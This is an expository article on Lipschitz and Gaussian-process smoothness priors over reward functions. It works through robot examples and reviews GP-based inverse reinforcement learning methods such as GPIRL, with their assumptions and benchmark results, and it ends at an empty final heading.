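# Lipschitz and Gaussian-process priors over reward functions, and where they fail

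## What it means to assume that a reward is smooth

A reward function gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is. Engineers often cannot write this function down for a robot or language model, so they have the system learn it from people, who score outcomes, choose between options or demonstrate a task. People can judge only a small number of states, so the system has to guess the rewards of the others, usually by assuming that similar states have similar rewards. This kind of assumption, made before seeing any data, is called a smoothness prior.

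Smoothness priors come in two standard forms. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the reward can change from one state to another. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, usually chosen to make smooth functions more likely than rough ones. Both are used in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), in bandit algorithms (which look for a good option by trying a few of many), and in methods that let a machine explore without crossing a safety limit. Both can fail when the reward changes abruptly between neighbouring states, or when the measure of similarity between states leaves out something people care about.

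### A robot and two scores

Suppose a household robot moves along a wall, and its owner assigns a reward of 1 to the spot at the left end and 2 to the spot two metres along. What reward should the robot assign to the point halfway between them, or to a point five metres along?

Without a further assumption, the scores don't constrain the reward at any unscored point, because for any value, some reward function matches the scores and takes that value there. The same problem arises when the number of possible reward functions is finite. Suppose a floor has 100 tiles, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the owner scores five of them. Then $2^{95}$ reward functions agree with the scores, and for any unscored tile, exactly half of them put a 1 there. A learner that treats these functions as equally likely gives every unscored tile a probability of one half of having reward 1, just as it did before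 the owner scored anything. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the premise that nobody can make progress on optimising an unknown function without restricting it somehow.

A state $s$ describes the machine's situation, which for the robot is its position. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the distance to the wall or the type of floor covering, and designers usually describe a state by a list of features. The reward function $r$ maps each state to a real number. (Many papers let it depend on the action as well, and everything below still holds if "state" means a state together with an action.) A metric $d(s, s')$ is a rule for how far apart two states are. It must be symmetric, zero when the states are the same and positive otherwise, and a detour through a third state can never be shorter than the direct distance.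 For the robot, the obvious metric is distance along the wall in metres.

### The Lipschitz condition

A reward function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for every pair of states,

$$|r(s) - r(s')| \le L \, d(s, s').$$

The constant $L$ is measured here in reward per metre. If one value of $L$ satisfies the condition for a given function, any larger value does too. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) calls the smallest such value the "best" Lipschitz constant.

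Each score now limits the reward everywhere else. If the reward at $s_i$ is $r(s_i)$, then at another state $s$ it lies between $r(s_i) - L\,d(s,s_i)$ and $r(s_i) + L\,d(s,s_i)$. Plotted over a floor, these limits are two cones that meet tip to tip at the observation, one opening upwards and one downwards. With several observations the reward has to respect all the cones at once:

$$\max_i \big[r(s_i) - L\,d(s,s_i)\big] \;\le\; r(s) \;\le\; \min_i \big[r(s_i) + L\,d(s,s_i)\big].$$

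If $L = 1$ per metre, the score of 1 allows a reward from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, and the score of 2 allows 1 to 3, so the reward there is between 1 and 2. At five metres, the nearer score allows −1 to 5 and the further one −4 to 6, which leaves −1 to 5. These ranges are as narrow as the assumption permits, because the upper and lower limits are themselves Lipschitz functions that fit the scores. A learner that needs a single number can take the middle of the range.

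The two scores differ by 1 over two metres, so $L$ must be at least 0.5. They don't give an upper bound, because however many spots the owner scores, the reward could have a steep spike in one of the gaps. Finite data can show that a proposed $L$ is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, so the upper bound has to come from outside knowledge.

### Gaussian processes

The Lipschitz condition treats all functions under the cap alike, whereas a Gaussian process (GP) makes some more probable than others. A GP is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. To specify one, a user chooses a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(s, s')$, which gives the assumed covariance between the rewards of two states. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, informally describe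 a kernel as a function that returns the similarity of its two inputs. A valid kernel must make the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(s_i,s_j)$ at least zero for any states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and any weights $c_1,\dots,c_n$, because this sum is the variance of the weighted sum of rewards.

The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(s,s') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(s,s')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

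where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The amplitude $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the reward at any single state before the learner has data. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two states must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated: the correlation is 0.61 at one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, offer another way to picture it, by counting how often a random function climbs through a given level. For the squared-exponential kernel and the level zero, the expected number is $1/(2\pi\ell)$ per unit of distance, or one upward crossing about every 6.3 length-scales.

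Functions drawn from this GP are infinitely differentiable, which is a strong thing to assume about anybody's preferences. The Matérn kernels relax it with a smoothness parameter $\nu$. Writing $d$ for $d(s,s')$, the three in common use are

$$k_{1/2} = \alpha^2 e^{-d/\ell}, \qquad k_{3/2} = \alpha^2\Big(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\Big) e^{-\sqrt{3}\,d/\ell},$$

$$k_{5/2} = \alpha^2\Big(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{5}\,d}{\ell} + \tfrac{5d^2}{3\ell^2}\Big) e^{-\sqrt{5}\,d/\ell}.$$

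Draws with $\nu = 1/2$ are continuous but jagged, and they become smoother as $\nu$ grows. The squared-exponential kernel is the limit as $\nu$ goes to infinity.

All of these kernels are stationary, which means they depend only on the difference between two states. The same length-scale therefore applies in the middle of an empty room and at the top of a staircase.

Given scores $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$ at states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, where each score is the true reward plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the updated distribution is again a GP. With a prior mean of zero its mean and variance at a new state are

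$$\mu(s) = k_n(s)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$v(s) = k(s,s) - k_n(s)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(s).$$

Here $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of covariances between the scored states, $k_n(s)$ is the list of covariances between those states and the new one, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the scores. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the scored states jointly explain. If the kernel were zero for every pair of distinct states, $k_n(s)$ would be zero and the formulas would return the prior unchanged, as with the 100 tiles.

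In the robot example, with noise-free scores, $\alpha = 1$ and $\ell = 1$ metre, the halfway point has covariance $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ with each scored spot, and the scored spots have covariance $e^{-2} = 0.135$ with each other. By symmetry, each score gets weight $0.607/(1 + 0.135) = 0.534$. The mean is $0.534 \times (1 + 2) = 1.60$, the variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.607 \times 0.534 = 0.352$, and the standard deviation is 0.59. If the owner's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean drops to 1.31 and the standard deviation rises to 0.68.

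The same two noise-free scores lead to quite different conclusions under different priors:

| Prior | Halfway point (1 m) | Beyond the scores (5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, $L = 1$ | between 1 and 2 | between −1 and 5 |
| Lipschitz, $L = 3$ | between −1 and 4 | between −7 and 11 |
| Squared-exponential, $\ell = 1$ | 1.60, s.d. 0.59 | 0.02, s.d. 1.00 |
| Squared-exponential, $\ell = 2$ | 1.65, s.d. 0.17 | 0.70, s.d. 0.93 |
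| Matérn, $\nu = 1/2$, $\ell = 1$ | 0.97, s.d. 0.87 | 0.10, s.d. 1.00 |

Doubling the length-scale barely moves the halfway estimate, yet it cuts the standard deviation by more than two thirds. This extra confidence comes entirely from the prior, since the owner supplied no new information. The jagged Matérn kernel gives a halfway estimate below both neighbouring scores, because its estimate falls back towards the prior mean of zero within a metre. Far from the data, the Lipschitz range keeps widening, while the GP returns to its prior, a reward of about zero give or take one. Setting the prior mean to zero therefore determines the robot's reward estimate for places far from any score.

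The scores $y$ do not appear in the formula for the variance. If the owner had given the second spot −20 instead of 2, the halfway estimate would be about −10, but its standard deviation would still be 0.59, even though a reward of −20 is practically impossible under a prior with amplitude 1. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that the resulting intervals have their nominal coverage only if the true function looks like a draw from the chosen GP. Practitioners normally address this by fitting the length-scale and amplitude to the observed values, using maximum likelihood or cross-validation. This works well with hundreds of scores but hardly at all with two.

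A smoother kernel also makes the uncertainty shrink faster as data accumulate. For a Matérn kernel, the bound on the standard deviation that Kanagawa and colleagues review is proportional to $h^{\nu}$, where $h$ is the radius of the largest gap between observations near the point in question. Halving the gaps divides the bound by about 1.4 when $\nu = 1/2$ and by about 5.7 when $\nu = 5/2$. The faster rate is useful only if the reward really is that smooth, but assuming a large $\nu$ is tempting because halving the gaps on a two-dimensional floor takes roughly four times as many scores.

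### Three assumptions that sound alike

Much of the theory depends on another way to state smoothness, which uses the family of functions associated with each kernel, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The family consists of weighted sums of "bumps" $k(\cdot, s_i)$ centred on various states, together with the limits of such sums. Each function $r$ in the family has an RKHS norm $\|r\|_k$, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. Rougher functions have larger norms, and functions outside the family have none. For a finite sum $r = \sum_i c_i k(\cdot, s_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(s_i,s_j)$. Among all functions in the family that pass through a set of noise-free scores, the GP's posterior mean has the smallest norm.

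A paper may assume that the reward is Lipschitz, that it is a draw from a GP, or that its RKHS norm is at most some number $B$. These are different assumptions, and a function can satisfy one while violating another, although people often treat them as equivalent.

A reward equal to minus the distance to the robot's charging dock is Lipschitz with $L = 1$, but it has a sharp point at the dock. Every function in the squared-exponential RKHS is infinitely differentiable, so this reward has no RKHS norm under that kernel. Draws from the squared-exponential GP are also almost surely smooth, so they would not have this sharp point.

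The implication can also fail in the other direction. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, stresses that a Lipschitz kernel does not by itself guarantee Lipschitz functions. For example, the RKHS of the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$ on a line segment contains every function whose squared slope has a finite integral. On the segment from 0 to 1, this includes $s^{3/4}$, whose slope grows without limit near zero, so no $L$ can bound it. Draws from the corresponding GP are rougher still, with no well-defined slope anywhere. With the squared-exponential kernel, each draw on a bounded floor has a finite Lipschitz constant, but no constant chosen in advance covers all draws, because the slope at a point is normally distributed with standard deviation $\alpha/\ell$ and can exceed any bound.

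The least intuitive of these mismatches is between a GP and its own RKHS. Whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for all the kernels above on a stretch of floor, a draw from the GP lies outside it with probability one. Roughly, this is because a draw can be written as an infinite sum of fixed functions with RKHS norm 1, each multiplied by an independent standard normal number $Z_i$. The squared norm of the first $m$ terms is $Z_1^2 + \dots + Z_m^2$, whose expected value is $m$, which grows without bound as terms are added. Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this argument is only a heuristic, because the sum converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. The rigorous version uses Driscoll's 1973 theorem that the probability of a draw belonging to a given RKHS is either zero or one. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) recounts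 that Driscoll asked whether some other RKHS could contain the draws. Under suitable conditions, a slightly larger one does.

How much larger depends on the kernel and the number of features. For a Matérn kernel in $n$ dimensions, functions in the RKHS have about $n/2$ more derivatives than draws from the GP. That is one extra derivative for a position on a floor, where $n = 2$, and ten for a state with twenty features. For the squared-exponential kernel, the gap is slight, and both the draws and the functions in the RKHS are infinitely differentiable.

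None of this shows up in the predictions. The posterior mean is the same curve whether the designer had a random draw or a bounded norm in mind. What changes is the meaning of the error bars. If the reward is a draw from the GP, the halfway estimate of 1.60 comes with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard deviations either way, from 0.44 to 2.77. If the reward is instead a fixed function in the RKHS, there is a bound without any probability in it (for noise-free scores):

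$$|r(s) - \mu(s)| \le \|r\|_k \sqrt{v(s)}.$$

Using it requires a limit $B$ on the norm. The smoothest function through the robot's two scores has norm 2.13, so $B$ must be at least that large. As with $L$, the scores put no upper limit on $B$. If $B = 3$, the reward at the halfway point lies between −0.18 and 3.38.

A guarantee proved under one assumption does not carry over to another. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) compares nine guarantees for algorithms that learn how a system moves. Five require a bounded RKHS norm, which rules out a GP prior, and the other four assume a GP.

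The fixed-function view seems more natural for human preferences, because the owner has a single set of preferences that is not redrawn. A GP prior can still make sense as a record of the designer's uncertainty, but then a 95% interval describes that uncertainty and guarantees nothing about this owner. The fixed-function view is difficult to apply because it needs a bound $B$ on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very hard to derive from realistic prior knowledge. A designer can at least argue about a Lipschitz constant, since it is measured in reward points per metre.

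### How fast, and close in what sense

A kernel also comes with a metric of its own,

$$d_k(s,s') = \sqrt{k(s,s) - 2k(s,s') + k(s',s')},$$

and this metric ties the three assumptions together. If the reward is a draw from a zero-mean GP, the expected squared difference between the rewards of two states is exactly $d_k(s,s')^2$, as Flynn and colleagues note. If the reward is a fixed function in the RKHS, then $|r(s) - r(s')| \le \|r\|_k \, d_k(s,s')$. Fiedler describes this second fact as folklore. It means that every function in an RKHS satisfies a Lipschitz condition, with its norm as the constant, provided one measures distance the kernel's way.

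For the squared-exponential kernel, $d_k$ is close to $\alpha d/\ell$ for nearby states and never exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$. A norm of at most $B$ therefore implies an ordinary Lipschitz constant of $\alpha B/\ell$. For the robot, $B = 3$ gives $L = 3$ per metre, and the range allowed by the norm bound, −0.18 to 3.38, falls inside the range of −1 to 4 that $L = 3$ alone allows.

In this form, each assumption makes two claims. The first is how much the reward may change, or typically changes, per unit of distance. This rate is set by the constant $L$, the norm bound $B$, or the ratio $\alpha/\ell$ in a GP. The second is which states count as close, which the metric specifies. Doubling $L$ and halving every distance leaves the condition unchanged, so the overall scale of the metric is arbitrary as long as the rate is adjusted to match. But adjusting the rate can't compensate for a change in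 relative distances. Whether a metre of floor counts for more or less than some other difference between two states is a substantive claim about what the owner cares about.

A kernel's parameters contain an implicit assumption about how much each feature matters to the reward. The online chapter *Kernel Functions* describes a common variant of the squared-exponential kernel that gives each feature its own length-scale $\ell_i$ and measures squared distance as $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2/\ell_i^2$, where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the values of feature $i$ in the two states. If two states differ by one unit in a single feature, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61 when that feature's length-scale is 1, and 0.995 when it is 10. Leaving a feature out of the state description has the same effect as giving it an infinite length-scale.

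A wrong Lipschitz constant and a wrong metric need different repairs. Suppose the owner's reward for vacuuming a given spot is 5 points lower when a child is asleep in the room. Let the metric be metres along the wall plus $w$ whenever two states differ in whether a child is asleep. With $w = 5$, a constant of $L = 1$ allows the drop. With $w = 0.1$, $L$ has to be at least 50, and then a score of 1 on one spot permits anything from −49 to 51 a metre away, so the prior is no longer useful anywhere on the floor. With $w = 0$, the two situations are the same state to the learner, and no finite $L$ allows the drop. A GP that allows for noise can still fit the owner's scores, but it attributes the difference between them to the noise term $\sigma^2$ and predicts the same in-between value for both situations.

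## How a Gaussian process infers a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes a person, the expert, acting in some environment and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. It gets no scores like those the owner gave each spot in the robot example. Its data are paths, which list each state and the action the expert took there. It usually also has the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If the learner recovers the reward function, it can use that function to plan in an environment where the expert never demonstrated anything.

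### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the expert always takes the best available action. A reward of zero everywhere then explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. More demonstrations can't rule it out.

A model in which the expert sometimes errs rules out the zero reward for anyone who behaves systematically, but it leaves plenty of others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a lemma that describes all of them. Let $\pi_t(a|s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Pick any function $\nu_t(s)$ that is zero at the final time. Then the reward

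$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big] + \nu_t(s)$$

produces exactly the behaviour $\pi$, where $s'$ is the next state. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward, and even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour can't tell them apart.

The ambiguity matters only when the learner has to do more than copy the expert in the same environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards which explain the same behaviour can lead to different policies in a new setting, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among them. They plan with the centroid of a set of rewards that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead imposes normalisation constraints, for example by fixing the reward of one "anchor"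 action in each state. With a GP, the learner prefers rewards that vary smoothly with the features of the state, and can also predict rewards for states that nobody has visited.

### What a noisy expert's choices reveal

The later GP methods mostly build on GPIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) introduced in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. It uses the maximum-entropy model of the expert, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. For single actions, the model consists of three equations:

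$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad P(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

Here $T(s'|s,a)$ is the transition probability, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there. $V(s)$ is a "soft" maximum of the $Q$ values. With two actions worth 1 and 2, it is 2.31, and when one action is far better than the rest, it is very close to that action's value. The expert therefore almost always chooses the best action when it is far better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. $Q$ and $V$ depend on each other, so the learner has to sweep repeatedly through all the states to compute them, and must do this again whenever it changes its estimate of the reward.

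The reward $r(s)$ of the current state appears in $Q(s,a)$ for every action, so it cancels out of $P(a|s)$. An action is therefore evidence only about how the rewards of the states that the available actions lead to compare with one another. These states include $s$ itself only if the expert can stay there or come back.

Suppose the robot's owner stands midway between two spots, steps to one of them, and the demonstration ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability of stepping right is $1/(1 + e^{-0.9D})$, where $D$ is the reward on the right minus the reward on the left. Rewards of 1 on the left and 2 on the right give a probability of 0.71, and so do rewards of 101 and 102. If the owner steps right 7 times out of 10, the likelihood is highest at $D = 0.94$. If the owner steps right every time, the likelihood keeps rising as $D$ grows, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

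Now add a zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel, an amplitude of 1 and a length-scale of one metre. The most probable value of $D$ depends on how far apart the spots are:

| Steps to the right | No prior | GP, spots 2 m apart | GP, spots 0.5 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 of 10 | no finite estimate | 2.08 | 0.72 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Ten steps out of ten show clearly which spot the owner prefers, but the prior largely determines the estimated size of that preference. When the spots are close together, the same behaviour gives an estimate about a third as large, because the GP prior gives a low probability to a big difference between neighbours. After a thousand steps, the prior has almost no influence on $D$, at least when the owner is inconsistent enough to reveal the size of the preference. Even then, the steps don't determine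 the overall level of the rewards, so the prior mean of zero sets it by placing the two rewards equally far above and below zero.

Levine and colleagues remark that a complete stochastic policy determines the reward uniquely. This is true up to an added constant for rewards that depend only on the state, if the available moves differ enough. But a complete policy specifies the exact probability of every action in every state, and a handful of demonstrations provides far less information.

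### How GPIRL combines the two

GPIRL makes the reward a function of the state's features and places a GP prior over that function. The learner could instead give each state its own reward and adjust these numbers to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, but Levine and colleagues reject this because the result would have no meaningful structure and would not carry over to new states.

Ordinary GP regression needs observed outputs, which IRL lacks. A 2025 review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, sets up GP-based IRL as regression on noisy reward values, but this hides the hard part of the problem, because the expert only supplies actions. GPIRL handles it by treating the rewards at a limited set of states, called inducing points, as unknowns to estimate. Let $u$ be the list of these rewards. The rewards of all other states then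 follow from the posterior-mean formula without noise,

$$r = K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u,$$

where $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points and $K_{ru}$ those between all states and the inducing points. A full Bayesian treatment would average over every reward function compatible with $u$. No closed formula exists for that average, because the probability of the demonstrations depends on the reward through the whole planning calculation. Levine and colleagues therefore set the variance around the mean to zero.

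The covariances come from a squared-exponential kernel with a separate length-scale $\ell_m$ for each feature $m$. Levine and colleagues write it with a prior variance $\beta$ and relevance weights $\lambda_m = 1/\ell_m^2$, which GPIRL learns from the demonstrations. The designer chooses the features, but the data determine how much each one contributes to the distance between states.

GPIRL then looks for the inducing rewards $u$ and kernel parameters $\theta = (\beta, \lambda)$ that maximise

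$$\underbrace{\sum_{(s,a)} \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big]}_{\text{fit to the demonstrations}} \;\underbrace{-\; \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K_{uu}| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi}_{\text{GP prior}} \;+\; \log P(\theta),$$

where the first sum runs over all demonstrated state–action pairs and $n$ is the number of inducing points. The quantity $u^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u$ is the squared RKHS norm of the estimated reward, so for a fixed kernel, GPIRL trades fit against the same measure of complexity that appears in the worst-case bounds for GPs. The determinant term penalises kernels that let the inducing rewards vary widely and independently, which means those with a large $\beta$ or short length-scales.

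Without the last term, the method would break down in a revealing way. As $\beta$ or all the relevance weights shrink to zero, $|K_{uu}|$ does too, and $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$ grows without limit. As long as $u$ shrinks along with them, every other term stays finite. The best-scoring solution would then be a reward of zero everywhere, the same trivial answer that a prior was supposed to exclude. Levine and colleagues prevent this with the hyperparameter prior

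$$\log P(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(K_{uu}^{-2}\big) - \sum_m \log(\lambda_m + 1).$$

The first part becomes hugely negative as the kernel degenerates, that is, as one inducing reward becomes almost determined by the others. The second part encourages the use of few features. The method also assumes a little noise in the positions of the inducing points. This multiplies the covariance between any two distinct points by $\exp(-\sigma^2\sum_m\lambda_m)$, with $2\sigma^2$ fixed at 0.01, and keeps $K_{uu}$ invertible when two points match on every relevant feature.

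Levine and colleagues search for the maximum with L-BFGS, a gradient method. The objective usually has several local maxima once the kernel parameters are free, so they restart the search from random values. As inducing points, they use the states on the demonstrated paths and some random states. Inverting $K_{uu}$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, but the time needed to extend the reward to other states grows only linearly with the number of those states.

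To predict rewards in a new environment, GPIRL computes the features of each new state, applies the posterior-mean formula and plans with the result. States whose relevant features resemble those of an inducing point get a reward similar to that point's, and states unlike any inducing point get a reward near zero. GPIRL ignores the variance at this stage, so the planner treats an estimate of zero based on many demonstrations the same as one based on none. Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance to avoid regions where the reward is very uncertain and to tell the expert where more demonstrations would help.

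Later work on Bayesian IRL pursues something close to the second idea. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to choose the starting state of the next demonstration to maximise the expected information about the reward, and contrasts this with choosing it to learn a reliable policy. A learner meant to infer the reward might request demonstrations near states it already knows to avoid, which would be wasted effort if it only needed to act well.

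### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The learner can move in four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in other cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and zero elsewhere. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

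In one version, the features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. In the other, they are binary indicators of whether each distance is below 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, which makes 128 features with two colours. The true reward changes abruptly at fixed distances. The binary features already mark these distances, while in the continuous version GPIRL handles the abrupt changes with a modified, "warped" kernel.

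The demonstrations were paths of length 8. To score a learned reward, the experimenters computed the best policy for it and measured how much less true reward that policy would collect than the truly best policy. They called this shortfall the expected value difference. They repeated each test in 8 random environments and also transferred each learned reward to 4 more random environments without new demonstrations.

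With 16 or more demonstrations of length 8, or at least about 128 actions on a grid of 1,024 cells, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Plain maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, did much worse. It can't represent a reward in which being near colour 1 is good if colour 2 is also near and bad otherwise. FIRL, an earlier method by Levine and colleagues, can represent such a reward because it builds combinations of features, but it also fell short. They think this is because it assumes that the expert never errs.

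GPIRL also kept its accuracy with 32 demonstrations as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. This is the paper's best evidence for the learned relevance weights. A smoothness prior that weighted every feature equally would treat two cells with the same distances to colours 1 and 2 as very different whenever their distances to the distractors differed, and the demonstrations would cover only a tiny part of the feature space.

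The second environment was a simulated three-lane highway, where the learner can drive at up to four times the speed of the surrounding traffic. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, but penalises driving at more than double the traffic speed within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps and binary features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the training highway, but much better on new ones. The older methods had found rewards that reproduced the behaviour on the training highway but did not depend on the right features. Learning from human drivers in the simulator gave similar results. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that their model of expert error is a reasonable description of how people err.

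That conclusion seems a little generous. The human drivers were trying to follow a rule that the experimenters had written down, so the test measures how well GPIRL recovers a known rule from imperfect execution, not whether a smooth function of the given features can represent what drivers themselves care about. The synthetic demonstrations were easier still, because they came from the same expert model that GPIRL assumes. Levine and colleagues also say that they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well when a designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward. They reasonably add that this is often hard to ensure in practice.

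### Putting the prior elsewhere

GPIRL assumes that reward varies smoothly with a state's features. Other methods apply a GP to something other than the reward, which changes both the calculation and what they assume.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, give each action its own GP, so the reward $r_a(s)$ depends on the action as well as the state. At each observed state, they draw a preference graph with the expert's actions in the top layer and all other actions in the bottom layer. An arrow from action $a$ to action $b$ says that the expert prefers $a$, and contributes the factor

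$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

to the likelihood. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the expert has taken several actions in the same state, the model treats them as equivalent and penalises the squared difference between their $Q$ values.

Qiao and Beling compute the $Q$ values by assuming that the expert will keep taking the observed actions from then on. This makes $Q$ a linear function of the rewards, with no maximum or soft maximum, and fitting the rewards becomes a convex problem with no misleading local optima as long as the kernel parameters stay fixed. The trade-off is a cruder smoothness prior, with a single length-scale per action instead of a relevance weight per feature. The GPs for different actions are also independent, so before any data arrive, the reward for turning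 left at a spot gives no information about the reward for turning right there.

Qiao and Beling tested their method in a gridworld where a learner had to get past obstacles to a goal square, and moves went as intended 65% of the time. They compared it with the original linear IRL algorithm from 2000 by solving 1,000 new problems with each learned reward. The GP method reached the teacher's goal more often, especially with few observed paths, and its success rate varied less. In a second test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner observed the expert in only half of the states, for example 60 out of 120, and used the GP to fill in the rest. With the resulting policy, the car escaped about as quickly as with one based on the true reward.

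Planning was also faster with the GP's rewards. On a 30 × 30 grid, it took an average of 35 seconds, compared with 75 for the linear method's rewards. Qiao and Beling suggest that the GP method tends to shape the reward in a way that gives the learner more feedback. This would be a useful side-effect of smoothness, but they did not test the explanation, and all of the test problems are small.

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, wanted to avoid solving a planning problem after every adjustment of the reward. They model the sum $f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s)$, where $V^*$ is the value of behaving optimally from $s$ onwards, and then recover the reward by subtraction:

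$$r(s) = f(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, f(s').$$

Any function $f$ gives a consistent pair of reward and value, so the learner never needs to plan during fitting. One version uses a neural network for $f$, and the other uses a GP with inducing points and relevance weights, as in GPIRL. But the smoothness prior then applies to the reward plus the value of what follows. Two neighbouring states with the same immediate reward can have very different futures, for example on either side of a one-way door. The prior makes such a difference improbable even though the reward itself is smooth. Li and Burdick tried the method on a small objectworld and on movement data from patients with spinal cord injuries, to estimate which postures the patients preferred under different kinds of electrical stimulation.

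In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) change the space in which the GP measures distance. They note that GPIRL's predictions are limited by the quality of its input features. GPIRL's relevance weights can only stretch or shrink each feature's axis. Jin and colleagues add a layer of GPs that maps the original features to latent ones, then model the reward as a GP over the latent features. They fit both layers together, so the demonstrations shape the latent space as well as the reward. The exact calculation is intractable, so they maximise a lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations.

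They tested the method on "binary world", a benchmark by Wulfmeier and colleagues whose reward is very far from smooth. Each cell of a grid has a red or blue dot, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. If one dot changes colour in a block with four blue dots, the reward becomes −1 in five of the nine possible cases and 0 in the other four, so none of the block's nearest neighbours shares its reward. All nine features matter equally, so learned relevance weights can't help either.

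Both GPIRL and the deep version did well in the world where the demonstrations took place, but the deep version did significantly better when Jin and colleagues transferred the rewards to new worlds. This may be because a GP with a short length-scale can fit each demonstrated block separately without making useful predictions for blocks that the demonstrations left out. In the deep version's latent space, blocks with equal rewards formed clear clusters. The deep version also did better on objectworld and on a version of the highway task, where its policies had the lowest probability of speeding near the police.

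The model with a latent layer still assumes smoothness, since the reward is a smooth function of the latent features, and these are noisy versions of smooth functions of the original ones. But the data now have more influence on which states count as similar. The demonstrations therefore have to support estimates of both the latent features and the reward. The rule behind binary world is simple and holds everywhere, which makes it easier to learn than many human preferences would be.

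*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a distance directly into the reward. The expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and the reward depends on the distance between a state's features and a learned parameter vector. This model is parametric and doesn't use a GP, but it still implies smoothness. If the reward is simply minus this distance, as with the robot rewarded for being near its charging dock, then it is Lipschitz with constant 1 in that metric whatever the vector is, so the demonstrations are needed only to determine the vector.

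### Demonstrations of what not to do

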